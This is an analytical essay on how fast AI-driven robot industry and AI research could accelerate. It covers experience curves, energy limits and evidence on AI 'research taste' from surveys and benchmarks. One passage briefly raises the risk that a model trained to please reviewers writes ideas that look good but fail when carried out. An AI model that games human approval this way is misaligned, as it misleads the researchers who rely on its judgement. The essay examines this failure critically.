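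The introduction to another podcast episode, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, suggests that a machine economy copying itself every few months could be a conservative estimate, since some complex organisms reproduce in days. The comparison with organisms shows what is physically possible, whereas the one-year estimates describe factories that people already know how to build.

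### How experience curves produce acceleration

If robot technology never improved, the number of robots would grow at a constant percentage rate. The acceleration in the model comes from an experience curve, also known as Wright's law, the regularity that unit cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production:

cost = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−1/d)

Q is cumulative production, Q₀ and C₀ are the starting production and cost, and d is the number of doublings of Q needed to halve the cost. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the existing robots can build twice as many in a year, so the growth rate of the robot population doubles.

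Hadshar and Davidson had no reliable curve for robots, so they collected values of d from other sectors. The last column follows from their numbers.

| Sector | Production doublings that halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
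| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. Hadshar and Davidson conclude from the whole table that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

The rows for the whole economy, chips and agriculture come from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues. *The Industrial Explosion* explains in a footnote that these rows count cumulative research spending, while the others count units produced. Each of these figures is therefore the reciprocal of an estimate of r, the returns to research. The 0.2 for chips corresponds to an r of 5, close to the 5.2 that GATE uses for hardware. To apply these rows to robots, Hadshar and Davidson assume that total robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does,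 because more robots supply more data and more chances to experiment.

The next table shows what their range for d implies. It starts with 100,000 robots, more than the number of humanoids anyone had built when they wrote, and assumes the first doubling takes one year. It also assumes cumulative production is proportional to the number of robots, so each doubling takes 2^(−1/d) times as long as the one before.

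| Doublings that halve the cost | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Robots when a doubling takes a week | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 million | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14 billion | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 39 trillion | 7.6 |

In the middle row, the first three of about 17 doublings take up half the time. If only 20% of output were reinvested, the 4.8 years would become 24.

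Figures for robots don't fit these curves well. Hadshar and Davidson guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If the number of robots doubles every six years, costs are halving in less than one doubling of production. Robots are probably getting cheaper partly because other industries have developed better batteries, motors and chips, though robots may simply have an unusually steep curve. If other industries are responsible for part of the decline, a rapid increase in robot production would by itself lower costs more slowly than the recent trend suggests.

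### How fast doublings could eventually become

Hadshar and Davidson use biology to estimate the shortest doubling time that technology might allow for robots. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats are a more conservative comparison and can double in about six weeks. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

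*The Industrial Explosion* called this estimate an upper bound on speed. A commenter objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, and one author withdrew the wording. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Machines might reproduce faster than any animal, or they might reproduce more slowly if something as simple as a fruit fly could never rebuild a whole economy.

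Growth also has to reach that speed before it hits a physical limit, which Hadshar and Davidson expect to be energy. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be about 10^14 of them. That is nine orders of magnitude more than the number built so far. If doubling times shorten tenfold with every five orders of magnitude of production, they would fall from a year to about six days by the time robots reached that limit. If it takes three orders of magnitude, they would fall to about nine hours. If it takes only one, they would fall to less than a second, which is implausible and a good reason not to extrapolate the curves that far.

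This calculation is sensitive to when the robots start reproducing. If factories still need people until there are ten billion robots, and the first one-year doubling begins only then, the number of robots could grow just 10,000-fold before reaching the limit. Doublings at the end would still take about 17 days if d is 3, and about two months if d is 5. The calculation also ignores other machinery, and Hadshar and Davidson warn that any type of equipment with a flatter experience curve could hold back the rest.

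### Does a superintelligence learn along the same curve?

All the values of d come from industries that people ran. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that d should be lower for a superintelligence, because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. The commenter expected growth to be perhaps two to four times faster.

The author who replied had the intuition that a superintelligence would cause a level shift, rather than the slope change the commenter had proposed. If the superintelligence learned ten times as much as people from each experiment and each robot, the industry would make a one-time jump along the same curve when the superintelligence took over, then continue at the old slope. For example, if people would have reached one-month doublings with 100 billion robots, the superintelligence would reach them with 10 billion.

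The commenter found that plausible, but asked whether it worked in the other direction, and gave the example of a group of mediocre ten-year-olds making robots with their wealthy parents' money. On the author's view, the children should need ten times as much production as Tesla to reach any given price, so their robots at a million a year would be as good and as cheap as Tesla's at 100,000 a year. The commenter doubted this, and predicted that data on car companies would show somewhat different slopes for different companies.

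The author thought the children would plateau. They might never make a working robot, or they might get the price down to some very high level and then learn nothing from more practice. People might plateau in the same way while a superintelligence kept improving. Car companies' slopes might differ for a while because the companies started with different technology or learned different amounts per car, but the slopes should converge over several orders of magnitude of production.

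The main argument given against a permanent difference in slope is that the superintelligence's advantage in learning per robot would keep growing with production, from 10 times at first to more than 1,000 times, and that there is no clear reason why it would.

The commenter replied that this is what happens at a plateau, because people can't get the price below it however much more they produce. Extreme ratios also occur whenever engineers succeed on the first attempt at something that would have taken other people long trial and error. For example, modern engineers can measure a chasm, apply physics and build a rope bridge that holds 100 men. An ancient culture might have managed it after about a thousand bridges that broke or used too much rope. Modern scientists can also detect a toxin in a food and add a cooking step to remove it, a step that traditional cultures might have taken thousands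 of years to discover.

These examples made the author less certain. People learned the scientific method through a great deal of trial and error, and it made all their later learning more efficient. A superintelligence might find new ways to organise technological development that bring similar gains, perhaps with an advantage of 10,000 to 1. The author allowed that these gains could arrive in one enormous jump or gradually. Gradual gains would look more like a permanently steeper curve.

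The author also conceded that the slope might depend on why experience curves exist. If costs fall more slowly over time because people become less productive as a technology gets more complicated, a superintelligence might have a better slope. The author favoured the usual explanation, that later improvements take more work no matter who does it, and still treated a human plateau as a ceiling on a shared curve rather than as evidence of different slopes.

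The bridge example is better evidence for a large advantage than for a growing one. Having no failures instead of a thousand gives the engineers an advantage of about 1,000 on one problem. The slope would be steeper only if their advantage were even larger on harder problems. They also relied on trial and error indirectly, since earlier experiments had supplied their physics and knowledge of materials.

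### The two versions worked through

A level shift multiplies Q in the experience curve formula by a constant, here 10, which is equivalent to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings of production. How much this lowers the cost of a robot depends on d, the number of doublings needed to halve the cost. Within the range for hardware industries, the cost falls tenfold if d is 1 and 2.5-fold if d is 2.5. If d is 5, it falls only 1.6-fold, so a superintelligence gains less from learning more per robot when the curve is flatter.

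The author's first reply described the jump as a 20-fold rise in effective production when actual production doubles. That holds only if the superintelligence also learns ten times as much from robots that people have already built, perhaps by going back over old records. If it learns more only from new robots, the first doubling raises effective production 11-fold, and after four doublings effective production has grown 9.4 times as much as actual production.

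A slope change lowers d itself. The table below starts from a curve with a d of 3 and compares a tenfold level shift with a slope change that lowers d to 2. Both sizes are illustrative. The last column shows how many times more robots people would have to build to match the cost the superintelligence reaches with the steeper slope.

| Growth in cumulative production | Cost advantage from level shift | Cost advantage from slope change | Learning advantage implied by slope change |
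|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 2.2 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1 million times | 2.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion times | 2.2 | 32 | 32,000 |

The level shift saves more until production has grown 100-fold. After that, the slope change saves more, and the advantage in learning passes 1,000, as the author feared.

But the version with the larger eventual advantage can still be slower. With 100,000 robots at the start and the same initial growth rate as before, people's curve leads to weekly doublings after 4.8 years. The slope change cuts this to 3.2 years and the level shift to 2.2, even though the level shift needs about six times as many robots to reach that point. The level shift is faster because it immediately speeds up the early doublings, which take most of the time. A much steeper slope, with d falling from 3 to 1, would cut the time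 to 1.6 years.

The two positions are also closer than the exchange suggests. A level shift assumes that the superintelligence's learning advantage stays at ten. If the AI kept getting smarter as the robots multiplied, repeated level shifts would together look like a steeper slope. In the table's example, the advantage grows with the square root of production, which lowers d from 3 to 2.

Hadshar and Davidson give a reason to expect some growth of this kind, though nobody in the exchange used it. They argue that an industrial explosion would feed back into the intelligence explosion by rapidly increasing the supply of energy and compute. More robots would then mean more chips, and probably smarter AI that learns more from each robot. How much this would steepen the slope depends on how learning ability grows with compute, which is as uncertain for robotics as for AI research.

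Data on car companies could test part of this. If more skilled companies have steeper curves even after production has grown by several orders of magnitude, that would be evidence against the level shift. The comparison would be hard because companies copy each other's designs and hire each other's engineers, which makes their curves more similar. It would also cover only a narrow, human range of skill.

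### Waiting for robots to wear out

In January 2026, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill returned to the subject in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*. They discussed the case for weekly doubling times, the limits natural resources might impose, and why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

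The equations give one possible reason for that last claim. With a fixed stock of chips, software progress accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. The whole-economy figure in the experience-curve table corresponds to an r of one third, so software progress would slow down. Robots with the same returns would still multiply faster and faster, because they grow exponentially even without better technology, and any fall in their cost raises the growth rate. More robots also make it possible to run more experiments.

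Early on, though, robots and laboratories would be scarce. According to Hadshar and Davidson, some technologies may not advance faster until an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure to run experiments. Learning more from each experiment would help most during this early period. An AI with plenty of thinking time could plan every detail of an experiment to learn as much as possible from it, and could keep a laboratory running around the clock.

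Some lessons about a robot's design take time to learn, however clever the learner is. Experience curves count a robot as experience as soon as a factory has built it, but a weakness in a joint may show only after a year of use. If the number of robots doubled every month, there would be about 4,000 times as many after that year, most of them with the same weak joint. Engineers can speed up wear in a test rig, and better theory would help them predict wear, but neither would reveal every fault.

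Durability might matter less in such an economy. Binder argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that a fast-growing economy is better served by cheap, disposable infrastructure. A robot that pays for itself in a month doesn't need joints that last ten years, and its makers could replace it with a better design before most of the slow-developing faults appeared.

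## Evidence on how large the taste multiplier is

Nobody has data on how much more a superintelligence would learn from each robot than people do. For AI research, there is some evidence on how much better the best human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and on how fast AI taste is improving. The evidence on people is mostly opinion from two small surveys. The evidence on AI comes from tests of how often a model picks the better option, which don't measure how much faster research would go if the model did the picking.

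### How much better the best researchers are

In the survey of eight researchers that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for *AI 2027*, taste accounted for most of the difference between top and median staff. The median estimates of the top staff's advantage were a factor of 6.25 for all skills together and 3.25 for taste alone. If the advantages multiply, the skills other than taste are worth a factor of about 1.9.

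A later AI Futures Project survey asked 12 people to compare top researchers with both the median and the 90th percentile. Their answers roughly fit the model's assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Under that assumption, if the top researcher in 1,000 has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, a 90th-percentile researcher should have about 1.7 times the median, and the top researcher about 2.2 times as much as the 90th-percentile researcher. The last ratio would be larger if each standard deviation multiplied taste by more near the top.

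This check covers only the upper half of the range. Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed that salaries differ less between the worst and the median researcher than between the median and the best, probably because companies don't hire anyone below a certain standard. An AI with the taste of a company's weakest researcher may therefore be closer to the median researcher than a bell curve implies.

Medians from samples this small are imprecise. With 12 answers, a 96% confidence interval for the median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. With eight, a 93% interval runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest. These intervals also assume a random sample, but the eight researchers were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland.

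The estimate also depends on whom the respondents had in mind as the best. Suppose someone says 3.25 while thinking of the best of 100 colleagues, who is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median. Extending the same curve to the best of 1,000 gives 4.8. If the respondent was already thinking of the best of 1,000, the figure stays at 3.25. The AI Futures Project's settings of 3.7 to 4.35 all lie between 3.25 and 4.8.

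A larger survey also wouldn't solve the problem that people judge their colleagues' taste mainly by results. A researcher with a good record usually gets more compute and better collaborators, and some of the best records are partly luck. Both effects would make the gap in taste look larger than it is.

### Borrowing a rate from other skills

The AI Futures Project first set the slope of AI taste from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Lifland's original slope, for example, corresponds to AI moving from the median to the top of the human range in about 18 months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, acknowledges that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

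The method works if AI acquires research taste much as it acquired the other skills. That is doubtful, because research ideas are harder to score than code. Companies can usually train AI on skills that people can score, so a sample of measured skills probably overstates the rate for a skill with slow, ambiguous feedback.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) takes a more optimistic view, suggesting that research taste might be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. This gives a reason to expect AI's taste to improve, but no estimate of how fast.

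### Judging ideas on paper

The simplest direct test of taste is to show a model some research ideas and ask which is best. *TastyBench*, the citation test from the first section, took its 38 papers from 200 published in early 2024, keeping only those on methods for improving mathematics, coding and reasoning. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. A second model then chose between pairs of ideas, and its choices implied a ranking. Its score was the correlation between that ranking and a ranking by how quickly the papers were cited.

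Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, even when they were told that only citations mattered. Longer summaries barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525, roughly two correct choices in three, only when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. *TastyBench* treated that score as a rough lower limit for superhuman taste and concluded that the models fell short of it. It did not conclude that the models were worse than people, because no people had taken the test. Citations also depend on factors such as authors' prestige, and all three models date from 2025.

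*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a more careful test, with a human baseline. It measures how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each question's proposals, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussing disagreements.

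Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched another's only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident of after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and added pairs of proposals for different questions. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree 77% of the time. A stricter estimate, using only pairs where the same second researcher scored both proposals, is 83%, but it covers just 50 pairs.

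The 53% means either that these researchers have little taste in common or that three proposals by one model for the same question differ too little in quality for anyone to rank them. Either way, the 77% describes human judgement on the clearest cases. It measures agreement rather than correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were good.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The others scored as low as 41%, and none of them was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would also score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, because more time to reason raised its score from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time.

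Some of the models' errors come from misunderstanding the task. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models gave this a lot of weight anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, which is much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. A better prompt might therefore close part of the gap with people without any improvement in taste.

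A commenter on *TASTE* argued that the test gave both sides too few resources. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. A lab deciding how to use a month of compute would think for longer, so the test may measure first impressions more than considered judgement.

### Choosing the next step in real research

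Taste includes deciding what to try next during a project, as well as choosing the project. Anthropic tested this with records of its own staff's work. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

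Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so these figures don't show that the model has better taste than the researchers. In a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, described in a footnote, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, the model would win most comparisons overall only if more than two thirds of all research decisions were of the kind that leads to a detour.

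Anthropic's control for judge bias shows that Claude doesn't simply prefer its own output. But in both sets, the judge has the result of the researcher's step and can only predict the result of the model's step, since nobody tried it. The judge can therefore easily mark down a researcher's step that failed and favour one that worked. Hindsight probably explains part of the difference between 64% and 20%.

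The trend is more useful than the levels, because both models were tested at the same moments with the same kind of judge. A rise of 13 percentage points in five months is a real sign of improvement, although each figure has a standard error of about four points. But nobody can convert that rise into standard deviations among human researchers per year, because there are no human win rates to compare it with. Anthropic could have provided them by also asking other researchers, some of them outstanding, to propose a next step at the same 129 moments.

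### Parity with experts on P-Zero's tasks

The most favourable result for AI comes from the P-Zero Research evaluation that influenced the August 2026 settings. Halstead wrote at the time that, in preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on P-Zero's verifiable tasks. He gave no sample size and did not say who the experts were or how P-Zero had compared them with the model.

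The same model scored near chance on *TASTE*. Both results can be right, because *TASTE* judges safety proposals by researchers' opinions rather than by verifiable answers. A model could be good at predicting which of two methods will work without sharing safety researchers' views about which problems matter. Companies can also train models on verifiable tasks, and these are probably more relevant to forecasts of AI progress because researchers can measure software efficiency. But taste also includes choosing which problem to work on, the part least likely to have a verifiable answer.

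If the result holds up, AI taste is ahead of what forecasters expected. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would have the taste of a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. Opus 5 has not replaced any leading company's coders, so parity with experts would mean that taste reached the human range before coding was fully automated. Halstead concluded that human-level coding is probably closer as well.

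However, parity at one date is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving. An AI that matches the experts in August could have risen quickly from far below them or slowly from just below. Estimating the rate of improvement requires scores for several generations of models on the same tasks, and the spread of scores among the human experts.

### Whether good-looking ideas work

All the tests so far except P-Zero's depend on someone's opinion of an idea or on its popularity. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

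The same three researchers then tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the model. Each expert spent over 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

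This is a serious problem for any benchmark that scores only proposals, because a model can learn to write ideas that reviewers like faster than it learns to come up with ideas that work. The study used a 2024 model, so it isn't evidence about the taste of AI in 2026. But the gap between the two kinds of score could exist for any model, particularly one rewarded in training for pleasing human readers.

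Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by checking predictions against experimental results. They collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Standard models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up related papers was right 77% of the time. On the pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. It was also right on 63.6% of unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have read.

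If this study's results generalise, AI can learn to predict new experimental results from past ones, even when the underlying model starts with no such ability. An AI company has records of far more than 6,000 experiments, including failures that are never presented at a conference. The human experts in the study did no better than chance. People probably predict better in their own specialism and with more time, but if this result generalises too, the typical expert seems to have very little skill at predicting which published method scored higher. The best researchers could therefore be much better at this than the median researcher, though the study doesn't show that any of them are.

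### Why accuracy is not a multiplier

None of these percentages is a taste multiplier, and converting one into the other takes assumptions that no benchmark tests. Suppose that the logarithms of experiments' values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of several experiments. Suppose also that a researcher's impressions correlate with these values, with a correlation of c. Then

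accuracy on pairs = ½ + arcsin(c)/π

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. The table shows how much a researcher with each accuracy gains by running the experiment that looks best instead of a typical one.

| Accuracy on pairs | Choosing from 2 | Choosing from 10 | Choosing from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 77% | 1.5 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
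| 100% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 12 |

The difference between 60% and 77% is worth a factor of 1.3 to someone with two options, 2 to someone with ten and 3 to someone with 100. If experiments varied twice as much on the logarithmic scale, the last factor would be 9. So two forecasters could accept the same benchmark result and still disagree by a factor of seven about what it means for research. (The scores on *TASTE* don't belong in this table, since they measure agreement with people on pairs chosen for being clear.)

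The same calculation is a rough check on the surveys. With ten options, perfect judgement gets only 4.7 times as much as a typical choice. A top researcher with perfect judgement would get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher only if the median researcher's accuracy on pairs were about 55%. Wen and colleagues' experts scored 48.9%, so a factor of 3.7 is at least possible, though it would be hard to believe if they had scored 75%. It is easier to reach if researchers choose from more options or if the best researchers also design and interpret experiments better.

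### An experiment that would measure it

None of the tests above measures progress per unit of experiment compute, which is what the takeoff models need. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on faster progress, even with abundant AI labour.

One existing result comes fairly close. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

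The agents made about four times as much progress as the two people, but this isn't a taste multiplier of four. The agents worked for many more hours, and Anthropic doesn't say how much compute the people used. Better choices, faster coding and more attempts could each explain the difference. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so they fell short on the judgement a lab needs when it has to learn from small experiments.

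A proper test would separate choosing experiments from running them. Median researchers, top researchers and several generations of AI models would all work on the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a small language model to a given standard. Each participant would decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent would write and run everyone's code, so programming skill would make no difference. Every participant would get the same amount of experiment compute, and the score would be the gain in software efficiency, measured on a larger model that nobody could access during the test. Using a larger model would penalise tricks that work only at small scale.

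*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) already provides some of what this would need. It takes five papers from leading AI conferences and keeps each paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods, but removes the new method the paper proposed. Across 39 sub-tasks, an agent has to come up with its own ideas, run the experiments and try to beat the human baselines. To measure taste, somebody would have to add human participants with the same compute budget, and use problems whose solutions appeared after the models' training data ended. Otherwise a model might remember the answer and appear to have excellent judgement.

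Repeating the test with several compute budgets would help modellers decide whether taste should multiply compute or output in their equations. Suppose a top researcher with 100 hours of chip time achieves as much as a median researcher with 1,000. Her taste is then equivalent to ten times the compute. If she also makes three times as much progress as the median researcher when both have 100 hours, her taste multiplies output by three. Modellers could use whichever multiplier stays constant as the budget changes.

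Luck is the main practical obstacle, since a few experiments account for most progress. If luck alone gives the natural logarithm of progress a standard deviation of 1 between attempts, reliably detecting a 3.7-fold difference between top and median researchers would take about ten attempts per group. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation in taste, a factor of about 1.5, would take nearly 90. Ten attempts by top researchers, each lasting a few weeks, would be expensive but affordable for a large AI company. Kwa wrote in his notes on the December model that experiments on research taste had become possible, and that he and David Rein were thinking about how to do them.

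The slope for AI participants may be easier to measure than the human multiplier, because more attempts require only compute. Under Lifland's December settings, two models with a tenfold difference in effective compute should differ by a factor of about 1.8 in progress per experiment. About 45 attempts by each model would be enough to detect that difference. The result would give the exponent m without placing either model on a human scale or assuming that taste rises like other skills.

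## The same tenfold gain placed in different parts of a model

Even a good measurement of research taste would not settle a forecast, because a modeller still has to decide which part of the equations research taste affects. Suppose a test showed that AI makes ten times as much progress as the median researcher from each experiment. Research in the model could then go ten times faster or hardly speed up at all, depending on where the modeller enters that gain. Unless a source is named, the figures below are illustrative calculations from the models' formulas, not published results.

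### One gain in three places

Take a CES function with equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, which is Davidson's best guess for how poorly research tasks substitute for one another:

F(L, K) = [0.5 K^(−0.5) + 0.5 L^(−0.5)]^(−2)

If labour and compute both start at 1, research effort is also 1. Multiplying either labour or compute alone by ten raises research effort to 2.3. Multiplying the whole output by ten raises it to 10.

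Once AI has made labour plentiful, a tenfold gain in compute raises research effort far more than a tenfold gain in labour. With labour at 1,000 and compute still at 1, research effort is 3.76, close to the ceiling of 4 for that amount of compute. Another tenfold gain in labour adds only 4%, while a tenfold gain in compute instead raises research effort to 33.

| Starting point | Gain counted as labour | Gain counted as compute | Gain as a factor on the whole |
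|---|---|---|---|
| Labour 1, ρ = −0.5 | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 10 times |
| Labour 1,000, ρ = −0.5 | 1.04 times | 8.8 times | 10 times |
| Labour 1,000, ρ = −0.2 | 1.5 times | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| Labour 1,000, ρ = 0 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Where a model places the tenfold gain matters most when labour is plentiful and substitutes poorly for compute, which is the situation sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect.

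Applying the tenfold gain to the whole output increases progress the most. In this formula, it has the same effect as multiplying both labour and compute by ten, so it fits a gain that saves both. Choosing a better experiment saves both, because nobody has to write the code or use the chips for the bad experiments it replaces. Designing a smaller experiment that answers the same question saves mostly compute, and thinking faster about the design saves only labour. Research taste probably includes some of all three, so applying its gain to the whole output may overstate its effect.

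A modeller could instead raise ρ. With labour at 1,000, matching a tenfold gain requires raising it from −0.5 to about 0.03, which turns labour and compute from complements into weak substitutes. This is a much bigger claim than it sounds, because it removes the ceiling.

The penalty for parallel work can also shrink the gain. If research effort F enters the law of motion as F^λ and λ is 0.5, a tenfold gain that multiplies F makes progress only 3.2 times as fast, while one that multiplies F^λ makes it ten times as fast. The AI Futures Model doesn't apply its penalties to taste, which makes sense if better judgement doesn't cause researchers to duplicate each other's work.

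Counting smarter AI as labour is still common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, describes AI systems that expand "the effective R&D workforce" as they get better and faster, though it adds that limits on experiment compute and data may slow them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds it implausible that first-year computer science students, however many there were, could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

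### How a gain in coding shrinks on the way to research progress

A real example of a gain that enters as labour comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

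Research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to the speed of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. A researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up research 1.77 times. With the same two formulas, a tenfold gain in code would speed up research 1.9 times, and a tenfold gain in everything a researcher does would speed it up 3.5 times.

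The eightfold figure probably overstates the increase in useful code. AI may write more lines for the same function, or researchers may ask for tools they would never have bothered to write themselves. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, an estimate Kwa calls sketchy, researcher uplift falls to around 2. He also notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of 2. It described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". If that is right, counting AI's contribution as labour has been reasonable so far, but would become less reasonable as AI's judgement improved.

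### A gain that happens once and a gain that continues

A factor that multiplies the whole output can still have only a temporary effect on growth. If β is 1 and research inputs stay constant, the law of motion adds the same amount to software efficiency every year. If efficiency starts at 1 and rises by 1 a year, it doubles in the first year. A tenfold gain in progress per experiment raises the yearly addition to 10, so efficiency grows 11-fold in the first year instead. But it grows only 1.9-fold in the second year, from 11 to 21, and 1.5-fold in the third.

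The next table compares this case with one in which taste rises as software improves. T is the taste multiplier, S is software efficiency, and β is 1 throughout.

| Software efficiency after | No gain | Tenfold gain at the start | T rises with S^0.5 | T rises with S^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 11 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 3 | 21 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 years | 4 | 31 | 6.3 | 98 |
| 4 years | 5 | 41 | 9 | 3,100 |

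With constant inputs, progress accelerates only in the last column, because only there does taste rise faster than research gets harder. For the first two years, progress in that column is behind progress from the one-time gain. By the fourth year, it requires taste more than 15,000 times the median researcher's, whereas the AI Futures Model gives its superintelligent AI researcher a taste of between 51 and 82. A limit on taste would therefore end the acceleration long before that.

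How long a one-time gain lasts depends on β. After a tenfold gain, the percentage growth rate returns to its old level once software has improved by a factor of 10^(1/β). If β is 1, that factor is 10, and reaching it takes about 11 months in the example. If β is 0.3, the factor is about 2,200, and reaching it takes three years. A temporary gain of that size could change the world as much as a self-sustaining acceleration.

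If research inputs are growing, a one-time gain puts software ahead of schedule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research inputs have roughly tripled each year. At that pace, a tenfold gain eventually puts software about 2.1 years ahead of where it would have been, whatever the value of β. The lead then stops growing, so this is a level shift, like the one in the debate about whether a superintelligence would learn along the same experience curve as people.

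### Better judgement about only part of research

AI's judgement could also keep improving on some problems and not on others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this case with two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each kind accounts for half of a task's compute, making one ten times more efficient makes the whole task about 1.8 times more efficient, and even unlimited progress on that kind would only double overall efficiency. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt", which fades unless AI starts to improve the other kind too.

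The paper predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures. Some of these problems also leave little room for improvement. For example, low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. A high taste multiplier measured on such problems would be a poor guide to how much the same AI could help research as a whole.

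Another possibility is that taste is the part of research that AI can't yet do at all. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, people do all the tasks that AI can't, and those tasks hold back everything else. An AI that learned to choose experiments would then help by shrinking the share of tasks reserved for people. How much this helps depends on how much AI labour is available:

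| AI labour, relative to the human staff | Effect of ten times more AI labour | Effect of cutting human-only tasks from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.0 times the research | 1.5 times the research |
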